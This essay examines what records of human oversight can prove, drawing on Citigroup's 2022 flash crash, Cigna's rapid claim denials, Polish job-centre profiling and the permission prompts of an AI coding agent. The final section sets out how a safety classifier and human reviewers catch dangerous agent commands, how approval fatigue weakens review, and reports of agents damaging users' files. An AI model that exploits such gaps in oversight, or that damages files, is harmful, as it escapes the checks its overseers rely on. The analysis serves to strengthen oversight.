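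The first press reports gave a simpler explanation. Bloomberg's *Citigroup's Fat-Finger Trade Seen Costing Bank More Than $50 Million*, published a month after the error, quoted people familiar with the matter who said the trader had added an extra zero. An extra zero would have produced a $580 million order, less than half of what Citigroup sold by mistake.

The trader checked the size of the basket, but the field they checked was wrong. It normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. This was the number the trader expected, and a minus sign may not have looked odd on a sale. If the feed had been working, the field would have shown about $444 billion. Several other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at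 them.

Citigroup had two types of automatic limit to catch such errors. A hard block cancels an order that exceeds the limit, and the trader can't override it. A soft block only displays a warning, which the trader can dismiss.

| Limit | Type | Threshold | Effect on the basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each order | Soft | $50 million | Trader overrode the warnings |
| Order's share of average daily trading | Soft | 30% | Trader overrode the warnings |
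| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million | Trader overrode a warning that gave no value |
| Value of each order | Hard | $2 billion | With the next limit, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Number of shares in each order | Hard | 200 million | See above |
| Order's share of average daily trading | Hard | None for orders sent to the algorithms | Would have stopped every order at 95%, the limit on another route |
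| Value of the whole basket | Hard | None in London | Would have stopped every order at $4 billion, the limit in New York |

At 8:56 a.m., a window opened with 711 warning messages, 18 of them visible without scrolling. It had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the first without scrolling through the list.

The FCA and the PRA count hard blocks differently in their notices. The FCA's summary refers to two hard blocks, which are the two limits in the table. The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages among the 711, all concerning the 58 orders that the system cancelled. If each limit produced one message per order, seven orders must have exceeded both. The remaining 646 messages were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed all of them with one click.

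A second window, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion in total. The trader clicked "OK".

The orders went to an algorithm designed to carry them out gradually over the rest of the day, in line with the usual volume of trading. The trading system rejected seven orders because of missing data or closed markets and accepted the other 284, worth $189 billion. Selling began at 8:56:40. Further automatic controls suspended 242 orders after they had started to trade, but the remaining 42, worth $24.6 billion, could continue. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

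At 9:07 the trader opened a different system to check that a junior colleague had correctly booked the client's side of the trade. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising share prices, but it showed a fast-growing $800 million bet on falling prices. The trader went back, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, and it lost $48 million.

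The law firm Linklaters calculates in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that automatic controls stopped about 95% of the basket. The algorithm also worked slowly enough that most of the remaining 5% had not reached the market when the trader noticed the error.

### Why an override log would have been misleading

A log of the trader's decisions alone would have shown investigators that one person overrode 646 warnings and then confirmed a sale of $196 billion. The timing would have looked even worse, because the first window opened no earlier than 8:56:00 and the orders started trading at 8:56:40, so the trader dealt with both windows in at most 40 seconds. Reading 711 messages at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes.

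The log would have been accurate and would have proved that the trader didn't read the warnings. It would also have suggested that the trader knew the order was dangerous and sent it anyway, which is much less plausible given what the screen showed.

The 646 overrides were a single decision. The window mixed hard and soft warnings in one list that filled 40 screens of up to 18 lines each, and the system let traders override the soft warnings without scrolling through it. The most useful message would have been the one about the total value of the basket, which the bank calls "Wave notional", but it was at the bottom of the list. It also relied on the same missing market data, so instead of giving a figure it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

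Traders also had reason to think the window was unimportant. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed the window after it warned of a problem with price limits, and the orders then took unusually long to trade. The trader told the bank that colleagues often saw the window because of problems with market data and price limits. Linklaters suggests that the window's design may have trained traders to click through it, much as people accept a website's terms and conditions. Programmers who approve a coding agent's commands many times a day could easily form the same habit.

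The screen doesn't completely excuse the trader. A $58 million order spread across 349 stocks averages about $166,000 per stock. Each warning included the reason it had appeared, such as an order worth more than $50 million or larger than 30% of a day's trading in that stock. Reading one line of the warnings carefully should have revealed that something was badly wrong.

The confirmation window is stronger evidence against the trader. It displayed a total about 3,400 times the intended amount, in a table with little else in it. The PRA omits this window from its account of the morning, which makes the trader look somewhat less careless. The FCA describes the window but not how the figure was formatted, and a twelve-digit number without commas would be easier to misread than the words "$196 billion".

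The trader was careless, but the evidence doesn't suggest they were reckless in the sense of knowingly taking the risk. They had just checked the basket's size and seen the number they expected. To learn this, an investigator needed evidence of what the screen displayed and of the failed price feed. An approval log would contain roughly the overrides, the trader's identity and the time of each click, which would not have been enough.

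Firms should therefore store what the overseer was shown together with each approval. For a window like Citigroup's, this would mean saving each field's values, the lines that were visible, whether the user scrolled, and the software version. The system already has this information when the user clicks, so storing it should take little extra work. Any count of overrides should treat one click as one decision, however many warnings it dismisses.

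### The monitors who missed it

Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to notice such an order while it was trading. Both belonged to the business side of the bank, known as the first line of defence, not its independent risk department.

The first team, the Algorithmic Service Desk, was away on scheduled leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the orders went out, it handed its work to the Electronic Execution desk, which normally monitored clients' orders. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, the monitoring screen received 284 alerts, each for an order worth more than $25 million. The employee covering could have seen from the screen that the orders all came from the same trader, but didn't report the alerts to anyone.

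Staff on the covering desk were answering clients' questions about the sudden fall in the market. They were also calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out what had caused it, although the answer was on their own monitoring screen. They found out that Citigroup was responsible only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

The second team watched for signs of disorderly trading across the whole bank, using a separate system that received only a selection of alerts. Citigroup's controls generated 234 alerts about orders they had suspended for producing too many messages, and the team saw only eight of them, or about 3%. (The FCA's notice sometimes counts these eight among the 284 alerts about large orders, but the PRA's figures show that they were separate.) The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had solved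 the problem. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

A log of responses would show that both teams failed to act in time, but not that they failed for different reasons. The covering desk received the alerts but didn't connect them with the falling market. The other team never received most of its alerts and was slow to act on the few it did receive. More training might help the covering desk, but the other team also needed a better filter. Investigators can distinguish the two failures only if the bank records which alerts reached which screen.

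Staffing also contributed. The FCA found that the monitoring operation had too few people with the right skills and that one post had been vacant for a year despite the bank's efforts to fill it. The person covering that morning was doing an unfamiliar job on top of their own during a market crash.

Earlier incidents at the same company show how much monitoring staff depend on the information their systems display. In May 2018, the monitoring system listed alerts in order of arrival, regardless of size, and did not link related orders. Staff resubmitted part of a rejected purchase to an exchange without realising that the purchase had a matching sale, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

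In January 2021, a software bug switched off several controls on outgoing orders. Four months later, the system began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The monitoring teams saw no alerts because the bug had disabled the control that should have raised them, and the exchange noticed the problem first. A review that counted only unanswered alerts would have found no fault with the monitoring teams.

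### Why the regulators fined the bank

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup's London company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. Neither regulator named the trader or found that the trader had broken any rule.

The rules require a firm to have systems that prevent erroneous orders. Someone on a trading desk will eventually type a number into the wrong box, so the regulators asked why the bank's systems had let the mistake reach the market. The most damaging fact was that Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the value of a whole basket since May 2013, but the bank never introduced it in London. The FCA concluded that this control would have cancelled the entire basket, and it based its fine on the revenue that the desks using the system had earned since May 2013.

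In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had good reasons for overriding soft blocks, including in the system that the trader later used. They warned that this could let erroneous orders disrupt the market. The PRA also criticised the bank's controls in its annual feedback in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

This resembles Uber's failure to review the video of its test drivers. If Citigroup had measured how often traders overrode the warnings, it might have found that they dismissed nearly all of them and that the window gave little protection. Neither regulator reports an override rate, so it's unclear how bad the problem was.

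Staff had also been weakening other safeguards without adequate checks. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank relaxed a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than 5%. It raised the limit to 15% and did not review it until after the crash. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another desk changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. To judge an overseer fairly, an investigator therefore also needs a history of the limits that shows who changed them and when.

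The regulators could obtain evidence much more easily than the families who sued Tesla. The PRA complained that Citigroup had sometimes produced incomplete documents, which slowed the investigation. But the PRA could order an independent expert review of the bank's systems, and did so ten weeks after the crash. The reviewer found that Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time and had never followed an order through all the systems. It had therefore never tested what would happen downstream if a trader mistakenly overrode a soft warning.

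Citigroup attributed the incident to "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes", in a public statement quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024). The statement is accurate, but it leaves out that the trader who made the error also identified and corrected it, while two monitoring teams failed to.

Citigroup placed the trader on leave during its internal review, according to Bloomberg's 2022 article, and Bloomberg reported after the fines that the trader had since left. The regulators penalised only the company, whereas in Tempe prosecutors charged the operator and cleared Uber. The comparison is imperfect because the harm in the Citigroup case was far smaller and the regulators were enforcing rules about firms' systems. Still, penalising the company gives it a much stronger reason to fix a bad screen than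 charging the operator does.

### Better blocks

Within two weeks of the crash, Citigroup had introduced a $4 billion hard block on the value of a basket in London and cut the hard limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. It had also blocked orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading and restored the 5% price limit.

These changes almost certainly made the bank safer, because the same basket could no longer leave the order system. The evidence for them is better than for most of Uber's changes, since the effect of a fixed limit on a known order is easy to work out. However, the new basket limit of $4 billion is still 69 times the amount the trader meant to sell, so the bank must rely on its other limits to catch smaller mistakes.

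Insurance Journal's *Citi Fined by Swiss Exchange Regulator Over 2022 Fat-Finger Flash Crash* (2025) reports that in April 2024 Citigroup almost transferred about $6 billion to a customer by accident, because an employee had pasted an account number into the field for the amount. As in the 2022 crash, the number was correct but in the wrong field. A different part of the bank was responsible, so this doesn't show that the trading desk's new limits failed. The Swiss exchange's regulator fined Citigroup 500,000 francs for the 2022 crash, and Germany's regulator also fined it.

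The crash also led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to review how firms across the EU check orders before sending them. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects firms that use trading algorithms to have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A limit that a trader or their desk can override doesn't count as a hard block, and traders must not get around a hard block by splitting an order.

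Two of the recommendations on soft blocks address what went wrong at Citigroup. First, overriding a warning should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. If asked for the quantity, the trader might have entered 58 million in the same wrong field again, but if asked for the basket's total value, the trader would have had to type $444 billion. Second, repeated warnings should alert the staff who monitor trading, so that someone else can check before the damage grows. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, adds that firms should collect statistics on how often their controls trigger to judge whether the controls work.

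ESMA also says that trading is algorithmic if an algorithm sets an order's price, timing or size, even when a person approves every order. Otherwise, firms could use that approval to argue that the rules don't apply to them, because the law defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention". The briefing is not binding, but the principle is sensible, because human approval is a poor substitute for a hard block when the person clicks "OK" 40 seconds after a warning appears.

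### Moving business to private phones

Citigroup's trader could not avoid leaving a record, because every order had to pass through the bank's systems. Traders can much more easily move their conversations to channels the bank doesn't record.

Recording alone did not stop traders from misbehaving. In November 2014, the FCA fined five banks, including Citigroup, a total of £1.1 billion for failing to control their foreign exchange businesses. Traders at different banks had shared confidential information about clients' orders in electronic chat rooms and tried to manipulate exchange rates. The banks stored these chats, which later gave investigators some of their best evidence of the misconduct.

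A trader who learns from such cases might behave honestly, or might switch to a private phone, as American regulators found many bankers had done. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC because its staff had discussed business over WhatsApp, text messages and personal email, none of which the firm had preserved. They included managing directors and supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's communications policy. The missing messages also affected other investigations, because the firm had often not searched personal devices when the SEC asked it for documents.

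The regulators then examined the rest of the industry. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion, and the CFTC imposed a further $710 million. By the end of 2024, the two agencies' penalties for such "off-channel" messages exceeded $3 billion. British regulators imposed much smaller fines. In 2023 the energy regulator, Ofgem, fined a Morgan Stanley company £5.4 million because its energy traders had used WhatsApp on private phones.

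The American campaign slowed sharply after the change of administration in January 2025. The week before, the SEC had announced one last group of settlements, in which 12 firms agreed to pay a total of about $63 million. Two of its Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had called on the agency in 2024 to rethink its approach. Firms still had to keep business messages, but they had less reason to fear a large fine merely for failing to do so.

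Critics of the campaign reasonably argue that a bank can forbid business on private phones, train its staff and inspect some devices, but can't see every message without intruding badly on people's private lives. Some clients also prefer WhatsApp, and a banker who replies to one there may have nothing to hide. But if supervisors themselves ignore the policy, the bank has hardly made a serious effort to enforce it.

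These cases show that recording pushed conversations onto unrecorded channels, but not how much misconduct moved with them. The SEC penalised firms for failing to keep messages and didn't have to prove that the messages concealed fraud, and many may have been harmless. A bank can't find out by counting suspicious messages on its recorded channels either, because the count would fall whether traders became more honest or just more careful about where they wrote.

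A better test would use evidence that traders can't hide by switching to a private phone. For example, researchers could compare unusual trading before takeover announcements at banks that tightened their surveillance and at similar banks that didn't. If suspicious trades fell more at the banks with tighter surveillance, the surveillance probably reduced misconduct, but if only suspicious messages fell, it's more likely that traders moved their conversations to private phones.

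Organisations that oversee AI systems can avoid some of this problem by recording decisions in the tool where people make them. A reviewer can discuss a case on a private phone but still has to approve it in the system, so switching apps won't keep the approval out of the record. The record will not include everything the reviewer thought or said.

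## Cigna's claim reviews: an average of 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, could reject patients' claims much as Citigroup's trader dismissed 646 warnings with one click. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal Cigna records from the previous year. Over two months, the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours.

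### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers a particular test or treatment necessary. When a bill arrives, software checks whether the list contains that pair of procedure and diagnosis codes. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer can reject a claim on medical grounds.

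Former employees told ProPublica the medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay such claims, because an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests.

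PxDx follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, so it isn't AI in the usual sense. But it puts the reviewer in the same position as AI would, because software proposes a decision, the queue is long, and signing is much quicker than checking. Approving decisions in bulk is arguably easier to defend when the rules are fixed, because a doctor can study the list once and know how the software will treat every claim, whereas an AI model's mistakes may differ from one patient to the next. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 challenges UnitedHealth's use of an AI model, nH Predict, to deny care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information.

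### Cigna's reply

Cigna responded that PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The company said patients have already received the treatment, so a denial doesn't keep them from getting it, and their doctor can resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code. It also said its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match.

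Most of this response doesn't address the finding. Software approved the 94%, while the 1.2-second average is for claims that doctors denied. Only the last point is a direct answer, and Cigna expanded on it in court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't provide another figure.

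Even without that figure, the number of denials limits how thorough the reviews could have been. According to the spreadsheet that ProPublica saw, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months contain about 40 working days. If she had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, she would have had an average of 9.5 seconds per claim, which is long enough to compare two codes but far too short to open and read a patient's file.

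Cigna's software had already compared each claim's diagnosis code with the codes Cigna covers, so a doctor who merely repeated that comparison added no medical judgement. Cigna's best defence is that the claims needed no more time, because anyone can see whether a code is on the list. For vitamin D tests, for example, the list has more than 200 codes. But two former Cigna doctors said the claims in the queue lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender, so even an hour's review might not have shown whether a patient was an exception to the rule.

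Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, was one such exception. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and a blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter cited van Terheyden's records, so even a longer review can lead to an unreasonable decision.

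### What dwell time can prove

A very short dwell time can show that a reviewer didn't read the file, although a long one doesn't prove that they did. An investigator first has to check that the reviewer hadn't already read it on paper, on another screen or during an earlier visit. The investigator also needs to know when timing began, and ProPublica reports the average but not how Cigna measured it.

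An average can hide large differences between cases. Suppose the doctors had spent five minutes on each of 1,000 claims and 0.2 seconds on each of the other 299,000, as fast as the doctor who did 50 in ten seconds. The average would still be 1.2 seconds. Nothing suggests that Cigna's doctors divided their time this way, but an investigator would need the time spent on each claim, or at least on each batch, to rule it out.

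A short review doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. An expert may recognise a hopeless claim immediately, and many of Cigna's denials were probably correct under its policies. Appeals are a poor guide to how many were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, about 15,000 of 300,000. According to ProPublica, the chair of a House of Representatives committee wrote to Cigna citing refusals to approve treatment in advance, about 80% of which were overturned. That figure justifies asking Cigna questions, but it can't be applied to PxDx, which checks cheaper and simpler services. A more reliable way to estimate how many PxDx denials were wrong would be to have independent doctors review the full files for a random sample.

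### Setting a floor

An organisation that uses dwell time needs to set a minimum, below which a proper review is implausible. It should base that minimum on measurements, because a manager's guess may be far too high for experts or far too low for complicated files.

The organisation could time experienced reviewers on a sample of real files, some with errors added. The minimum review time should be close to the fastest time at which reviewers still reliably catch the errors. The average would be too high, because half the careful reviewers might fall below it. Simple and complicated files need separate minimums, and the organisation should measure again whenever the review screen changes.

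Batches need a different calculation because some of the reading is shared. Suppose that 50 claims involve the same coverage policy, which takes 60 seconds to read, and that each patient's details take at least 10 seconds. The minimum time for the batch is 60 + (50 × 10) = 560 seconds, or just over nine minutes. Counting the policy reading separately for every claim would give 3,500 seconds, or nearly an hour, and would make a careful reviewer appear to have rushed. At Cigna's reported average, a batch of 50 would take one minute.

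When a review time falls below the floor, someone should check the case and the reviewer's workload before anyone is disciplined. If most of a department falls below it, the most likely causes are the quota and the staffing. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The company says they had no incentive to deny claims, but a scorecard that counts cleared cases does little to encourage slower reviews.

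### Faking the time

An employer that suspects reviewers of leaving files open to lengthen their times could measure keyboard and mouse activity, but employees can fake that too.

In May 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees from its wealth- and investment-management unit. The bank told the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, that the dismissals followed allegations of "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). Devices that imitate mouse movements cost less than $20, according to InvestmentNews.

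The disclosures leave out what the bank measured and whether it had set a target, so the case isn't evidence that a target caused the faking. It does show that some well-paid professionals in a regulated industry will probably fake activity if they think someone is tracking it. Activity data can also count against honest workers, such as a doctor who reads a long file without touching the mouse.

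Some employers might prefer a mandatory delay that keeps the "approve" button inactive for 30 seconds, for example. This stops people from clicking through 50 cases in ten seconds and shows managers how much time review takes. A 30-second delay on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have raised the total review time from 100 hours to 2,500. But a delay can't make anyone read, and it weakens the evidence, because every case shows at least 30 seconds whether or not the reviewer studied it. It also wastes experts' time on easy cases. If reviewers approve most cases within a second of the button becoming active, they are probably just waiting for it.

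The organisation could ask reviewers to enter something that only the file contains, such as the finding that rules out coverage. That would be harder to fake than review time, but software could still fill in the answer. The organisation would therefore also need seeded tests, which a reviewer can't pass by keeping a window open.

### Near-total agreement in Polish job centres

Public agencies have produced similar evidence by counting overrides. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored each piece of data from 0 to 8 and used the scores to calculate the profile. The first profile went to 2% of people, the second to 65% and the third to 33%,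 according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society.

Staff could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. A questionnaire with preset answers is very unlikely to have judged more than 99% of people's circumstances correctly, so the figure suggests that human review did little to correct the algorithm. HIIG reports that the rules made a profile difficult to change, which partly explains the low rate, so the rate doesn't show that the staff were careless.

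The count may also have missed some disagreement. A clerk who thought a profile was wrong could have changed the interview answers until the algorithm produced a different profile. The record would then show the clerk agreeing with the computer. An agency that wants to know how often staff disagree should therefore log changes to the inputs as well as overrides.

Cigna's review times don't show whether a reviewer would ever have disagreed. Poland's override rate has a different weakness, since it doesn't show whether reviewers looked at the cases. A reviewer who never disagrees is in a much weaker position if each review takes two seconds than if it takes ten minutes, because the slower reviewer may simply be supervising a good system.

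Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament had not set out the profiling in a statute, and the government abolished it the following year. The near-total agreement was useful evidence for critics, but the tribunal did not base its ruling on it.

### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd considered whether the case could continue, assuming the patients' allegations were true. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement. Drozd found it unreasonable to read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who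 spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits but let some patients continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and broken California law by using PxDx. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the review times matter more than they would in a dispute over whether each test was necessary.

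Three of the six patients could not pursue those claims because they could not show that PxDx had handled their bills. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a particular letter after every PxDx denial and that no such letter existed for these three. The patients had no evidence to the contrary. As in the Key Largo case, the company held the records that would show what had happened. Insurers could avoid such disputes by stating in every denial letter which documents the doctor opened, when, and whether software had proposed the denial.

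Cigna still contests the central facts, and no court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is correct. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether services were medically necessary. By August 2026 it had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients' lawyers to ask to represent everyone in the same position. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

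### Laws that require a clinician's judgement

California already allowed only competent licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. Its SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds rules for insurers that use "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in these decisions. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Because the law covers any "other software tool", an insurer would gain nothing by arguing that a system like PxDx isn't AI or an algorithm.

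Other states have passed similar laws. Texas has banned automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required medical directors to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

These laws leave out many patients. Most Americans who get health insurance through work are in plans where the employer pays the claims and hires a company such as Cigna to run the plan. Federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

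The laws are also hard to enforce without records of the reviews. California's law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to log what the doctor opened, whereas the EU's AI Act requires a log of who confirmed a biometric match. An insurer could appear to comply by adding a box marked "I have considered the patient's history". A regulator checking whether the doctor had done so would need the review times, the list of files opened and a sample of the decisions, much of which only the insurer would have.

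## Claude Code's permission prompts: what approval rates show

A programmer supervising a coding agent can approve a command as quickly as Cigna's doctors could sign a denial. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask many users for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how users responded to these requests, along with a test of how often people notice a dangerous one. Most people in the test missed it. Claude Code now leaves most of these decisions to software by default.

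### How the agent asks for permission

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In Manual mode, it stops and shows a prompt before most actions that change files, run commands or connect to the internet. In Anthropic's example, a request to run a project's tests, the prompt displays the command and a short description. The user can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for similar commands, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", or "No". Commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder, usually run without a prompt.

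In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Users can also have the agent write a plan before it changes anything, then approve the plan or send it back with comments.

A company can collect an approval log from its programmers' sessions, and *Monitoring*, Anthropic's manual for this feature, explains how to set it up. According to Anthropic, each entry gives the time, the tool, the answer and a label for where the answer came from.

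| Label | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| user_temporary | The user approved the action once, or allowed similar file access for the session |
| user_permanent | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" |
| user_reject | The user chose "No" |
| user_abort | The user closed the prompt without answering |
| hook | A script that the user or company had installed |
| config | Software, because of a saved rule, company policy, the current mode or a similar setting |

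By default, the log leaves out the command itself. It might show that someone approved a command at 10:42, but not whether the command ran a test or deleted a database. For the log to be useful after an accident, the company needs to have turned on logging of the full command text.

If a user chooses "don't ask again", the log records that click once and labels every later command allowed by the resulting rule as "config". The label doesn't identify the rule, so an investigator may struggle to connect a harmful command to a click from three months earlier.

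A separate feature, also off by default, records the time between each permission prompt and its answer. These times have the same weaknesses as Cigna's review times. Administrators can stop programmers from redirecting the log to another server, so the employer controls most of this evidence.

### The seeded test

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. The plan rejections suggest that users don't accept whatever the agent proposes. But people also reject a plan when they want to refine it, so many of these rejections were probably ordinary editing.

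Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

A 97% approval rate could mean that users weren't reading the prompts or that nearly all the commands were harmless. To find out how well people spot a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

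The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Having a person check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have required a great many prompts.

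People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to requests as they pile up, and it resembles the decline that Mackworth found in people watching for rare signals. However, each tester received only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the people who clicked fastest were most likely to reach 50 prompts, that would explain part of the drop.

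Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some may not have understood the command. Others may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The testers had no code or customers of their own at stake, so programmers working on their own projects might be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

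Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to change its own product and had built the classifier that outperformed the testers. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each refused, which matters because a classifier could catch every danger by blocking everything. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap by reporting that a previous version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's employees.

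A gap of 75 percentage points probably wouldn't disappear in a more realistic study, though it might shrink a lot. The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how well any particular programmer reviews commands at work.

### Why an approval rate says little

Suppose that 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands. A perfect reviewer refuses all five, and a reviewer with the testers' catch rate refuses 0.7 on average. Both will also refuse some harmless commands for being slow, unnecessary or not what the reviewer had in mind. If each refuses 29 harmless commands, the results look like this.

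| | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 5 | 0.7 |
| Harmless commands refused | 29 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 96.6% | 97.0% |

A manager could not tell these two reviewers apart by their approval rates. The number of harmless refusals would typically change by about five from one set of 1,000 prompts to the next by chance alone, which is more than the difference between the reviewers.

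*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing override rates with error rates, but the same problem limits that comparison. A reviewer who refuses 3% of commands when only 0.5% are dangerous will look vigilant, even if every refusal was based on personal preference rather than safety.

Changes in the approval rate over time are just as ambiguous. The rise from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article to 97% might mean that users had become less attentive, or that the agent had improved and was proposing fewer bad commands.

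### What a seeded test can measure

Seeded tests avoid this ambiguity, but they need a large number of seeded commands. Suppose a programmer catches 3 of 20, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with that result, is roughly 5% to 36%. It would be unfair to discipline the programmer on that evidence, because they might miss almost everything or might have more than twice the catch rate of the average tester in Anthropic's study.

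Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take around 200 tests, or nearly four years at one a week. Testing more often would distort the result, because people spot frequent targets more easily than rare ones. Programmers might also start to treat every alarming command as a drill.

Seeded tests are much more useful for judging a group. Anthropic's 1,053 tests, one per person, give an interval of about 12% to 16%. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans. A company could also use seeded tests to compare two prompt designs. With about 200 people per design and one seeded command each, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 14% to 25%.

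Permission prompts could be much better. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups.

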